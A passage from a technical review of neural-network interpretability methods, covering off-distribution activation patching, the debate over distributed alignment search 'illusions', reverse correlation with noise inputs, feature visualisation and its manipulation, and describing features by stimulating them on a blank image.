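| B, case 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | B |
| B, case 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | B |
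| B, case 1, plus δ | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | (0, 0, 0.5) | 0.5 | A |
| B, case 2, plus δ | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 | A |

Adding δ changes the decision in both cases, but through different units. In case 2, the first unit switches on, as it does for a natural class-A state. In case 1, the first unit receives 0.375 + 0.125 − 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25 and stays off. The third unit receives 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5 and switches on, although it is off in all four natural states.

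The problem in case 1 comes from the fourth activation. On average it is 0.5 lower in class A than in class B, so δ subtracts 0.5 from it. But in case 1 it is already zero, so subtracting 0.5 makes it negative, which never happens naturally. The third unit gives this activation a weight of −1, so the negative value pushes that unit above zero. The size of the effect doesn't reveal this problem, since s is higher in case 1 than in case 2.

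A departure can also have consequences that show up only in other contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third class, C, and a context value q from elsewhere in the network. If u₁, u₂ and u₃ are the outputs of the ReLU units, the scores are

    A:  u₁ + u₂ + 0.5u₃
    B:  0.25
    C:  u₃ + q − 1

The decision is the class with the highest score, and a tie between A and B goes to A. For case 1 of class B plus δ, the scores are 0.25, 0.25 and q − 0.5. When q is 0 the decision is A, as the researcher hoped, but it becomes C once q exceeds 0.75. No natural state leads to C unless q exceeds 1.25. So when q is 1, the patched network outputs C although no natural state would lead to it, and someone who had tested only contexts with q near 0 would have no reason to expect this. Grant and colleagues recommend testing interventions in several contexts but acknowledge that nobody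 can test them all.

### Harm depends on the claim

Whether these departures are a problem depends on what the researcher wants to conclude. The claim "Adding δ makes this network choose A" is true of both class-B states when q is 0, and the hidden pathway doesn't make it less true. But the claim "The network uses the units that δ activates to tell A from B" is false in case 1.

Even a harmless departure from the internal states that ordinary inputs produce can undermine a sufficiently detailed claim. For example, moving from (2, 3) to (4, 1) leaves the sum unchanged but changes both numbers being added, so it would mislead someone studying how much each weight contributes. But a researcher might deliberately push a network off-distribution to check that it really ignores some direction.

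An engineer who edits a fact in a model, for example by changing a layer's weights so that the model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, has succeeded even if the edit works through a previously silent pathway. The success therefore doesn't show that the layer stored the original fact. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, offer this as an explanation of an earlier finding that such edits can work in layers where the fact supposedly isn't stored.

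### A patch through a dormant direction

The main subject of that paper is patching a single direction instead of a whole component. If v is a direction of length 1, and h′ is the state on another input, the patched state is

    h + (v·h′ − v·h) v

Patching along a direction v replaces the state's activation along v with the activation from another input and leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged. Researchers often find v by distributed alignment search (DAS). They choose a variable that the network might compute, such as which of two names comes first, and work out what the output should be if that variable took its value from another input. They then keep the network's weights fixed and adjust v by gradient descent so that patching along it produces these outputs as often as possible. The success rate on new pairs of inputs is called interchange intervention accuracy. The general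 method learns a change of coordinates and assigns one or more of the new coordinates to each variable.

Because DAS selects directions by their effect on the output, it could select a hidden pathway. Makelov and colleagues argue that a patch along v works only if the activation along v differs between the two inputs and changing it changes the output. These two properties can come from different directions. The activation along a disconnected direction differs between the inputs but has no effect on later layers. The activation along a dormant direction is the same on every input, but would affect the output if something changed it. Patching along either direction alone does not change the output. Patching along their sum does, because the difference along the disconnected direction moves the activation along the dormant one.

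Their toy network has three hidden units and copies its input x to the output:

    h = (x, 0, x)
    y = 2h₂ + h₃

The first unit is disconnected, the second is dormant, and the third carries the signal. There are two ways of patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1:

    no patch                      h = (1, 0, 1)    y = 1
    patch h₃                      h = (1, 0, 5)    y = 5
    patch along (1, 1, 0)/√2      h = (3, 2, 1)    y = 5

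Both patches give the output for 5. Both also create off-distribution states, because they make the first and third units unequal, which never happens on natural inputs. But only the patch along (1, 1, 0)/√2 works by moving a unit that is always zero on natural inputs.

Makelov and colleagues looked for a real example by using DAS on the IOI task in GPT-2 small, patching between sentences that differed only in the order of the two names. They searched for a direction in the feed-forward block of layer 8, which lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers but had no significant role in the circuit that Wang and colleagues found. The block's output matrix turns 3,072 activations into 768 numbers, so changes along at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on its output. For comparison, they found a direction in the residual stream after the same layer. The table shows how much of the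 logit difference each patch removed. Figures above 100% mean that, on average, the patch made the model favour the wrong name.

| What was patched | Feed-forward block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only its causally connected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Only its disconnected part | 0% | 13.9% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

For the residual stream, "connected" means connected to the name movers, because every direction there affects something downstream. Removing the disconnected part barely changes the effect of the direction in the residual stream, but it removes most of the effect of the direction in the feed-forward block. Patching the whole block slightly helps the model. Makelov and colleagues conclude that patching the direction in the block creates a route that the model doesn't normally use, and they call the apparent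 discovery an interpretability illusion.

They also considered that the block might contain two real signals that normally cancel out, with the patch changing only one. They think this is less likely, partly because DAS found a direction with an even stronger effect when they replaced the block's weights with random ones. This is their best evidence, since random weights can't contain a mechanism the model learned for the task. It suggests that the direction exists because of where the block sits. If so, nearly every feed-forward block between two communicating components would contain such a direction, and it would be surprising if all of those blocks contributed to the task.

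### Are these illusions?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), from the group that developed DAS, accept that such directions are common but reject the label "illusion". They first object to the test that removes a direction's disconnected part and checks whether the effect survives. In the toy network, both sides regard h₃ as the faithful direction, but part of it is also disconnected, because changes along (0, −1, 2) don't affect the output. Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with this vector gives 1.8 instead of 5. Only 20% of the effect survives, so the faithful direction would count as an illusion under this test.

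This calculation doesn't rescale the remaining vector to length 1. With rescaling, patching along the faithful direction gives 5, the full effect, although Wu and colleagues suggest that rescaling would make this direction look even worse. The supposedly illusory direction also gives 5 after rescaling, because what remains of it points the same way. Without rescaling, the supposedly illusory direction retains 40% of its effect, twice as much as the faithful direction. So the test can't identify the faithful direction in this network with or without rescaling. That weakens it as a general definition of an illusion, though it can still be informative in GPT-2, where the connected part of the space has 768 dimensions instead of one.

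Their second objection is that a direction that represents something real will usually have a disconnected part. The inputs make a network's activations vary in certain directions, the later layers ignore certain directions, and there is no reason for these two sets of directions to be at right angles. Wu and colleagues conclude that these effects are inevitable in distributed representations and are part of how networks work.

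A change of coordinates supports them. If the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 becomes one of the toy network's axes, the same network computes

    y = x − x + x

Patching along that direction replaces the first x, which gives 5 − 1 + 1 = 5. In these coordinates the direction carries a real copy of the input, which another copy normally cancels. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that a similar change of coordinates in GPT-2 would mix activations from attention heads and feed-forward blocks, which appear to have different functions. Calling this an "illusion" therefore depends on treating those components as meaningful units.

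Third, Wu and colleagues object to the evidence. The direction in the feed-forward block changed the model's prediction in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. They point out that a percentage of the logit difference can exaggerate small effects. For example, lowering a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half the logit difference but hardly changes the model's behaviour. In the IOI experiment, however, the average logit difference was about 3.5, so removing 46.7% of it is a substantial change. Several heads in this circuit contribute to the answer, so a single component could matter without being able to reverse the answer alone.

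Wu and colleagues have a stronger case on factual recall, where Makelov and colleagues reported a similar effect in GPT-2 XL. Makelov and colleagues learned a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction found this way may only make the model return the other prompt's answer, and might not work for any other fact.

Makelov and colleagues are right that a successful patch along an optimised direction doesn't show that the network uses that direction on ordinary inputs, and the experiment with random weights is hard to explain otherwise. But a direction isn't spurious just because part of it is disconnected, and the same network can have several correct descriptions, as Wu and colleagues argue. The two positions are compatible if Makelov and colleagues are describing the network's usual mechanism and Wu and colleagues are describing everything its activations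 can be made to do. Both groups' results also support the advice to run DAS on the residual stream, where Wu and colleagues reached about 70% accuracy, compared with 4% in the feed-forward block.

### Keeping states close to natural ones

One remedy is to project the changed state back onto the natural ones. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trains a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, on a language model's activations and uses it to keep stimulated states realistic. Simpler methods project onto averages of natural states. In the ReLU example, Grant and colleagues report that this projection switches the third unit off and removes the change of decision. They take this as confirmation that the effect came from the departure from natural states.

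But the projection also removes the change in case 2, where the usual unit was responsible. Both changed states project to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the midpoint of the two class-A states, and the network's score for this midpoint is zero. An average of natural states isn't necessarily a natural state, so a patch that fails after projection may have failed because of the projection.

Grant and colleagues also suggest comparing the ReLU units that switch on after an intervention with those that switch on in natural runs. This check does separate the two cases, because the third unit is never on for a natural state while the first one is.

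Their main proposal is to change how DAS chooses directions. For each patched state ĥ, they average natural states that have the values the patch was meant to produce. If the patch should combine "first name is Mary" with "sentence is a question", they average states from questions whose first name is Mary. This average, h_CL, is the counterfactual latent vector, and DAS incurs a penalty for missing it:

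    L_CL = ½ ‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h_CL)

The total loss is the ordinary DAS loss plus ε times this penalty. In the seven-billion-parameter model, small values of ε brought the patched states closer to the natural ones without lowering accuracy. In a small network with ten artificial classes, the researchers applied the penalty only to the directions DAS had assigned to variables and dropped the ordinary loss. The earth mover's distance fell from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99%. Directions learned with the penalty also transferred better to classes with a different spacing. Over 30 training runs, smaller departures from the natural states correlated with better transfer, and a linear fit explained 73% of the variation.

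Grant and colleagues caution that smaller departures don't rule out hidden pathways. The penalty applies to harmless and misleading departures alike, and a small departure can still activate a unit that is normally just below its threshold. Vaidyanathan and colleagues' bound on the interaction effect has a similar limit because it depends on curvature as well as distance.

### Distance is a poor warning

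*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score a language model's answers during training, flags states that are unusually far from natural ones. It uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance relative to the natural spread in each direction. By default it flags distances above 2, and calls a flagged state pernicious if the patch's effect is at least 10% of the original difference in scores. These criteria are not enough, because a large effect may come from the usual mechanism. The distance threshold is also very low for long vectors unless one rescales the distance, since an ordinary draw from a normal distribution in 768 dimensions has a Mahalanobis distance of about 28.

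Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether distance works by building hidden pathways into four language models with up to seven billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so they changed none of the models' ordinary answers. The researchers could switch them off after an intervention to tell whether a successful patch had depended on them. The tasks were subject–verb agreement and choosing "he" or "she".

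Distance to the nearest natural state was a poor way to identify successes that depended on an added pathway. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on the pronoun task and no higher than 0.62 on either task. A score below 0.5 means that these misleading successes tended to be closer to natural states than the genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change can alter the decision through an added pathway, while the usual mechanism often needs a larger change.

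They had more success with the later layers. Their test limits each later feed-forward neuron's activation to its range in natural runs with the same output, and measures how much of the decision disappears. In the ReLU example, this would cancel the change in case 1 but not in case 2, because in case 1 the third unit is always zero in class A. The test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the added pathways pushed individual neurons outside their normal range. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. Projecting the later activations onto nearby natural ones helped in most of these cases, but not on the pronoun task in Qwen2.5-7B.

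On the pronoun task, when an added pathway pushed neurons out of range, 81% to 100% of DAS's successful patches relied mainly on that pathway. On subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, where the model's own signal is strong, the share was at most about 7%, though it was higher in the larger models. A penalty on unnatural activations in later layers reduced the share on GPT-2's pronoun task from nearly all to under 5%, with a modest loss of accuracy. But when the researchers barred DAS from the directions that carry the real signal, it still found some patches that worked, and almost all of these used the added pathways even with the penalty.

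The added pathways show what DAS can do when a shortcut exists, but not how common such shortcuts are. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successes with standard interventions depended heavily on neurons outside their normal range. Higher rates appeared only in Qwen2.5-7B, when Liu and Chen barred DAS from the main directions. About 30% of successes on subject–verb agreement then depended heavily on such neurons, although nobody knows whether a hidden pathway was responsible. The low figure for standard interventions is evidence only against pathways that push single neurons out of range. The same criterion caught at most 2.6% of the misleading successes from added pathways that worked through unnatural combinations. It would also miss pathways that run through attention heads or other token positions, because it limits only feed-forward neurons at the last position.

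## Noise and other artificial inputs

A researcher can also perturb the network's input instead of its units, by feeding it random or specially designed inputs and recording a unit's activation. This requires no ordinary examples. It gives causal evidence about what activates the unit, because the researcher sets the input, but it doesn't show how the unit affects later layers. An artificial input can also put the network into an off-distribution state, just as intervening on a unit can.

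### Reverse correlation

Physiologists developed the basic method for using noise inputs to study neurons that signal with brief electrical pulses, or spikes. Agüera y Arcas and Fairhall explain in *What causes a neuron to spike?* that early experimenters used simple stimuli with one or two adjustable properties, so they had to guess beforehand what the neuron responds to. White-noise images, in which the brightness of each pixel is an independent random number, remove the need to guess. The experimenter shows many of these images and averages the ones that came just before a spike. This method is called reverse correlation, and the resulting image is the spike-triggered average. For an artificial unit, the experimenter multiplies each noise input by the activation it produced and averages the results.

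Suppose a unit computes f(s), where s = w·x, and each entry of the input x comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The input splits into a part along w and a remainder r at right angles to it:

    x = (s/‖w‖²)·w + r

With Gaussian white noise, r is independent of s and averages zero, so it drops out:

    average of x·f(s) = (w/‖w‖²) · average of s·f(s)

Since s is normal with variance ‖w‖², integration by parts turns the average of s·f(s) into ‖w‖² times the average slope of f. Therefore

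    average of x·f(s) = w · average of f′(s)

The response-weighted average of the noise inputs points along the unit's weights w, whatever the shape of its activation function f, as long as the mean slope of f isn't zero. A ReLU has slope 1 for half of the noise inputs and 0 for the rest, so the average is w/2. A squaring unit, f(s) = s², has slope 2s, which averages zero. An input and its negative excite this unit equally, so they cancel in the average, and the unit appears to respond to nothing.

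A second-order version of the formula finds the missing direction:

    average of x·xᵀ·f(s) − (average of f(s))·I = w·wᵀ · average of f″(s)

Here I is the identity matrix. For the squaring unit, f″ is 2 everywhere, so the right-hand side is 2w·wᵀ, which determines w except for its sign. Spike-triggered covariance uses the same idea. It compares the covariance of the inputs that trigger spikes with the covariance of all the inputs to find the directions in which they differ. If the neuron responds to several directions, the two covariances usually differ in that many directions.

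In *Neural Logic, Invariance, and the Retina*, Dehghani (2026) simulated both kinds of unit with 120,000 noise inputs. For a unit with an increasing response, the average correlated with the true weights at 0.990. For a unit that depended on the square, the average correlated at only 0.061, but the covariance method reached 0.989. A flat average is therefore weak evidence that a unit is unselective.

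Both methods assume that the response depends only on the current input. Agüera y Arcas and Fairhall tested them on a simulated neuron that adds up incoming current, gradually leaks it, and resets after each spike. Neither method recovered the correct exponential curve, because each spike changed how the neuron responded afterwards. They found the curve by analysing only spikes that followed at least 75 milliseconds of silence, and by separating out the effect of the silence. A feed-forward image classifier has no such memory of earlier activity, though a recurrent network does.

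### Units deep in a network

A unit in a later layer rarely depends on the input through a single direction. If F(x) is its activation and F is reasonably smooth, Gaussian white noise gives

    average of x·F(x) = average of ∇F(x)

The gradient ∇F(x) lists how much a small increase in each pixel would change the unit's activation. Reverse correlation measures the average of this gradient over noise inputs, which may differ greatly from the unit's gradient on photographs.

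Consider a unit that activates when a patch of 100 pixels is bright:

    u = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₀₀ − 50)

If every pixel in the patch is 1, then u is 50. In white noise the bright and dark pixels mostly cancel, and their sum has a standard deviation of 10. The sum exceeds 50 about three times in ten million, so a million noise images would probably not activate the unit even once.

Reverse correlation with noise can also give a clear result for a unit that does nothing on ordinary images. Suppose pixels 1 and 2 are equal in every ordinary image, and a unit computes v = ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The unit outputs zero on all of these images, but reverse correlation gives (½, −½). This correctly describes the unit's weights, but they have no effect on how the network processes ordinary images.

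### Correlated inputs

One could use inputs that resemble natural images more closely, but neighbouring pixels in natural images tend to have similar brightness. If the inputs are Gaussian with mean zero and covariance matrix C, the formula becomes

    average of x·F(x) = C · average of ∇F(x)

Correlations between inputs, recorded in the covariance matrix C, distort the average. If two pixels each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, a unit that reads only the first will give an average proportional to (1, 0.9), as if it read both. Multiplying the average by the inverse of C, called whitening, recovers (1, 0).

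Whitening is exact for Gaussian inputs, and for any inputs if the unit's response is linear. Natural images aren't Gaussian and most units aren't linear. Four equally common images of two pixels are enough to make whitening fail for a unit that computes ReLU(x₁):

| x₁ | x₂ | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 0 | −1 | 0 |

The two pixels are uncorrelated, so whitening only divides each entry of the average by that pixel's variance. The average is (¼, ¼) and the variances are ½ and 1, so the result is (½, ¼). The second pixel seems to matter, although the unit ignores it. More data from the same four images wouldn't help, because the formula ½x₁ + ¼x₂ + ¼ already predicts all four activations correctly. The mistake would show up only if x₂ changed by itself.

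Sharpee, Rust and Bialek, in *Analyzing neural responses to natural signals*, showed how large the error can be with photographs. They simulated a visual neuron that spikes when the match between an image and a fixed pattern passes a threshold. The whitened average overlapped with the true pattern by only about 0.14, where 1 is perfect. They calculated the average from exact firing probabilities, so the error didn't come from too few spikes. In a similar simulation, whitening worked when they replaced the photographs with Gaussian noise that had the same covariance.

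Their alternative is to search for the direction v whose projection v·x gives the most information about whether the neuron spikes. This makes no assumption about the distribution of the inputs, and it reached an overlap of 0.92 from about 50,000 spikes. The researchers also simulated an auditory neuron and played it English and Russian prose. The two spike-triggered averages differed, but the most informative directions were almost identical. So some of the dataset dependence described earlier can come from the method of analysis rather than from a change in the unit's selectivity. However, these neurons were simulated and had one relevant direction, and the search becomes harder as the number of directions grows.

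### Averaging the noise that a classifier calls a "3"

In *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, Borji and Lin (2019) applied reverse correlation to whole image classifiers. They gave a million white-noise images to a convolutional network that recognised handwritten digits with 99.2% accuracy. They sorted the images by the digit the network assigned and averaged each group. The averages for 0 to 7 looked like those digits. The network classified most of the noise as 8, perhaps because an 8 shares much of its shape with other digits.

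Borji and Lin measured how much these averages captured by using them as templates and assigning each test digit to the template with which it had the largest dot product. Random guessing would be right about 10% of the time.

| Template for each digit | Accuracy on test digits |
|---|---|
| Average noise, convolutional network | 25.8% |
| Average noise, logistic regression | 47.6% |
| Average training image | 63.1% |
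| Weights of the logistic regression | 83.8% |

Because the convolutional network was almost always right, 25.8% is also roughly the share of its decisions that the templates reproduced. Logistic regression, which has no hidden layers, gave templates that worked better but didn't look like digits. How recognisable an average looks is therefore a poor guide to how much of a classifier's behaviour it explains. Borji and Lin suggest that the digit-like averages may mean convolutional networks extract features much as people do, but averages that account for only about a quarter of the network's decisions seem weak evidence for that.

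The method worked less well on more complex images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the averages didn't resemble the objects, although they scored 23.7% when used as templates. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the best result was 0.18%, where chance is 0.1%. That network assigned none of a million artificial images to 564 of the classes, much as the bright-patch unit above almost never activates on noise. The test was also harsh, because the images were 32 pixels wide and the networks had trained on images 224 pixels wide.

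Borji and Lin had more success detecting a planted shortcut. They put a small cross in the corner of half the training images of 0 and labelled those images 1. The trained network then classified any 0 with a cross as a 1. The noise averages showed a strong signal where the cross had been, although none of the noise images was designed to contain one. The trigger was tiny and always in the same place, and the task was simple, so the result may not extend to subtler triggers.

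They also used reverse correlation on single units and reported that the patterns it found matched the trained weights, as the formula predicts for first-layer units. Some ReLU units in the CIFAR-10 network gave no usable pattern, so the researchers replaced the ReLUs in its convolutional layers with tanh, a smooth function. This solved the problem but changed the network under study.

### When noise is more efficient than photographs

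Noise can still be the better choice if the researcher already knows a good deal about the circuit. Bagherian, Gornet and colleagues (2021), in *Fine-Grained System Identification of Nonlinear Neural Circuits*, simulated small circuits modelled on the retina and tried to recover their connections from inputs and outputs alone. They trained a second network with the same architecture to reproduce the outputs, then compared its weights with the true ones:

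    recovery score = 2·(W_learned · W_true) / (‖W_learned‖² + ‖W_true‖²)

A score of 1 means that the weights are identical. For one circuit with 36 non-zero connections, reaching a score of 0.9 took about 400 random checkerboards or about 630 natural photographs. With plenty of data, the two kinds of image worked equally well.

This is compatible with Sharpee and colleagues' results, because Bagherian and colleagues fitted the whole nonlinear circuit and so didn't need the formula for Gaussian noise or any whitening. The checkerboards likely did better because their squares vary independently, while neighbouring parts of a photograph largely repeat each other. But the fitting relied on strong prior knowledge of the number of layers, which connections were possible, and whether each one was excitatory or inhibitory. Without that last piece of information, recovery failed even with a large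 dataset. The circuits were also shallow, so the checkerboards could drive their units. Dehghani argues more generally that the choice of stimuli determines which properties of a neuron an experiment can detect, so white noise isn't automatically better than meaningful stimuli.

### Optimising an input to excite a unit

If random inputs seldom activate a unit, one can search for an input that does. Feature visualisation, also called activation maximisation, usually starts from a random image and repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction that raises the unit's activation. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives the step as

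    x ← x + η · ∂a(x)/∂x

where a(x) is the activation and η is the step size. The weights stay fixed throughout.

For a unit that computes an increasing function of w·x, the best input of a given length points along w, the same direction that reverse correlation finds. For the squaring unit, the search ends at w or −w, whereas the simple average gives zero. The search would also activate the bright-patch unit if it started from an image with a non-zero gradient. But in a deep network, unrestricted searches often produce high-frequency patterns that look like noise to people, so researchers usually penalise unwanted properties, such as abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels.

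Images optimised for a unit carry information about what activates it. In the experiments reported in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), people saw optimised images for a unit and then judged which of two new images would activate it strongly. They were right 82% of the time, against 50% by chance. But they were more accurate, faster and more confident when they saw natural images that strongly activated the unit. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues later found no evidence, in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), that optimised images gave people a better causal understanding of units than simpler alternatives.

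### How an optimised image can mislead

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks in which a unit's visualisation had nothing to do with its response to natural images. In one example, unit F responds to feathers and unit D to doughnuts. The researchers added a classifier E that outputs 1 for natural images and 0 for images produced during visualisation. With a large constant k, the rest of the circuit is

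    B = ReLU(D − k·E)
    C = ReLU(F − k·(1 − E))
    A = B + C

On a natural image, E is 1, so B is zero and A responds to feathers. During visualisation, E is 0, so C is zero and the search produces a doughnut through a hidden pathway that the artificial input switches on. When Geirhos and colleagues added such a pathway to every unit in the last layer of Inception-V1, an image classifier, its accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a second method, they made all 512 units in a layer of another network produce nearly identical visualisations without changing its accuracy. *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (2024) describes another attack, which made the visualisation of a "wolf spider" unit look more like a Dalmatian while largely preserving the network's accuracy.

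These manipulations matter most to someone auditing a network that somebody else trained. Geirhos and colleagues tested whether something similar happens without tampering by comparing how an unmodified Inception-V1 processes natural images and visualisations of the same class. They correlated the activations in each layer and scaled the results so that 1 was the similarity between two natural images of the same class and 0 was the similarity between images of different classes. The similarity between visualisations and natural images of the same class was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third.

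Some difference in the early layers is harmless, since a drawing of a cat and a photograph of one also differ in texture. But the mismatch continued into layers that respond to parts of objects, which is harder to dismiss. The test covered one visualisation method and the last-layer units of one network. It is good evidence that these images strongly activate the units by an unusual route, but it does not show how often they mislead people about what a unit detects.

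Geirhos and colleagues also proved that knowing which inputs give a function its highest and lowest values does little to help predict its other values. On numbers from 0 to 1, for example, x and x¹⁰⁰ both have their minimum at 0 and their maximum at 1, but at 0.9 the first is 0.9 and the second is about 0.00003. Without further knowledge of the function, nobody can guarantee a better prediction than the midpoint between its highest and lowest values. This holds for neural networks in general, and even for functions that are convex or always increase.

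The theorem rules out a guarantee, but people can still be right about real units 82% of the time. Their success must depend partly on their prior assumptions about images and how networks respond to them. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisation to form hypotheses but not to confirm them. Dehghani's account of a 1959 study of the frog's retina suggests how to go further. Some nerve fibres responded strongly to small dark objects, and the experimenters also varied the shape, movement and lighting to find out which changes mattered. Straight edges, for instance, had little effect on these fibres. A good hypothesis about a unit should likewise predict which changes to the input leave its activation the same.

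### Keeping optimised images close to natural ones

Many researchers have responded by restricting the search. MACO, for example, describes an image as a sum of waves, fixes the strength of each wave at its value in a typical photograph, and adjusts only the waves' positions. Moving the waves can still make a photograph unrecognisable without changing their strengths, so *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) overstates when it says that this method ensures the image stays within the natural distribution.

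*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts an image until the activations it causes in selected layers are distributed similarly to those caused by real reference images, rather than maximising a unit's activation. This discourages the repeated eyes or feathers common in older visualisations, and people found the results easier to interpret. For a unit inside the network, the reference images are natural patches that activate it strongly. The method therefore needs suitable natural data, and a different dataset could produce a different image.

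Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that looking for a single best image is itself part of the problem. The most probable point of a distribution can be very unlike a typical sample. In Gaussian white noise, for instance, the single most probable image is a uniform grey, which practically never occurs. They draw samples from a distribution instead:

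    q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(β·a(x))

Here p is the distribution of natural images, which a diffusion model approximates, and β controls how strongly sampling is weighted towards high activation. Among all distributions with the same average activation, q is the closest to p in Kullback–Leibler divergence. When β is small, the average image under q differs from the average natural image by β times the covariance between image and activation. Reverse correlation with natural images measures this same covariance before whitening.

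Zhou and colleagues tested this on 100 learned features of the vision model DINOv3. Four people rated how clearly each set of images conveyed a shared concept, on a scale from 1 to 4. The new method averaged 2.92 and MACO 1.92, a substantial improvement at similar levels of activation. The raters didn't test whether the concepts they saw predicted the features' activations on new images.

Natural-looking images also do not always activate a unit most strongly. *LINE* (2026) describes a method that searches through verbal concepts and generates a picture of each, without following gradients. Its images are easier to interpret but often activate units less than directly optimised ones, which tend to raise activation through uninformative artefacts. Whether to exclude these artefacts depends on whether the researcher wants to know what the unit responds to in normal use or everything that can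 activate it.

Görgün and colleagues note that when a generative model helps draw the picture, it is unclear which parts reflect the network under study and which come from the generator. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their preference for natural images could hide unnatural patterns that a network uses. The cross that Borji and Lin added to the corner of images of zeros is one such pattern. A generator trained only on clean digits would seldom draw the cross, but averaging white noise revealed where it was.

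## Stimulating a unit on a blank input, and reading it from the weights

Noise and optimised images can show what activates a unit. Finding out what the unit promotes doesn't require an input that activates it, because stimulation sets the activation directly. The network still needs an input to run on, and a blank one seems ideal because anything that appears in the output should then come from the unit.

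Let h₀ be the internal state that the blank input produces, d the unit's direction, α the strength of the stimulation, and F the computation from that state to the output. The experiment measures

    effect = F(h₀ + α·d) − F(h₀)

### A white image with one direction added

In a vision-language model, a vision encoder turns an image into a list of vectors, one for each patch of the image, and a language model reads these vectors along with a text prompt. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, stimulated features in the encoder and had the language model put the effect into words. Their procedure has four steps:

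1. Train an SAE with 8,192 features on a layer of the vision encoder, using photographs from ImageNet.
2. Give the model a white image, in which every pixel has the same value.
3. Add α times one feature's direction to the encoder's residual stream at every patch, and let the later layers run as usual.
4. Ask the language model to describe, in one sentence, the element that the image highlights.

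The usual alternative is to show the language model the five photographs that activate the feature most. The researchers marked where the feature was active, either by masking the rest of each photograph or by overlaying a heatmap. They also tried a combined method, showing the photographs while stimulating the feature.

They scored the descriptions in four ways. Overlap compares the area where a feature is active with the area that a segmentation model selects from the description. For the next two scores, an image generator drew pictures from the description. The ranking score is the probability that such a picture activates the feature more than a random photograph does, and the mean activation is how strongly the pictures activate it. The CLIP score uses a model trained to match images with text to compare the description with the active parts of photographs. These are the results for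 a middle layer of the encoder in Gemma 3, with a language model of 27 billion parameters:

| Source of the description | Overlap | Ranking score | Mean activation | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White image with stimulation | 0.211 | 0.675 | 0.324 | 0.186 |
| Masked photographs | 0.211 | 0.723 | 0.330 | 0.190 |
| Masked photographs with stimulation | 0.216 | 0.788 | 0.461 | 0.193 |
| Photographs with heatmaps | 0.198 | 0.791 | 0.364 | 0.187 |
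| Photographs with heatmaps and stimulation | 0.203 | 0.838 | 0.505 | 0.189 |

Stimulation on a white image did about as well as photographs on overlap but worse on the ranking score. Combining stimulation with photographs improved every score. Results for a second model, InternVL3-14B, were broadly similar. In a later layer of Gemma 3's encoder, stimulation alone had a ranking score of 0.773, close to the 0.782 for masked photographs but below the 0.857 for photographs with heatmaps.

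All four scores test whether a description matches what activates the feature. Stimulation shows what the feature conveys to later layers, which may be different. A low score could therefore mean that the description is poor, or that it correctly describes an effect that differs from the feature's usual inputs, and none of the scores can distinguish between the two.

The main advantage of the white image is that researchers don't have to search for photographs that activate the unit. Each description takes one run, whereas the usual method first runs the encoder on a whole dataset. The approach still depends on natural images, because the SAE learned its directions from 1.28 million photographs.

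### Branches described as birds

Photographs can also mislead the language model, because they contain more than the feature responds to. From the photographs, the model described one feature as "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms". Stimulating the feature on a white image gave "Dense cluster of thin, intertwining branches with small, dark berries", and the combined method gave "Flowering tree branch". Birds often sit on branches, so a feature for branches may have birds in most of its top photographs.

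Ferrando and colleagues looked for this bias in the 300 features whose overlap scores differed most between stimulation and photographs. They counted the features for which stimulation produced a description of background and another method produced a description of an animal.

| Model and marking | Photographs alone | Photographs with stimulation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, masks | 23 | 12 |
| Gemma 3, heatmaps | 125 | 116 |
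| InternVL3, masks | 19 | 13 |
| InternVL3, heatmaps | 125 | 117 |

The count for stimulation alone is zero by definition, since every case starts from a background description that stimulation produced. The methods disagreed most on these 300 features, so the counts don't show how common the bias is among all features. The comparison between masks and heatmaps is still informative, because hiding the rest of the photograph prevented most of the errors, while adding stimulation to a heatmap prevented only a few.

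The description from photographs generally scored better when it resembled the one from stimulation. Comparing the two can therefore help in deciding which descriptions to trust, although two methods can agree and still be wrong.

### Random directions and an unexpected bird

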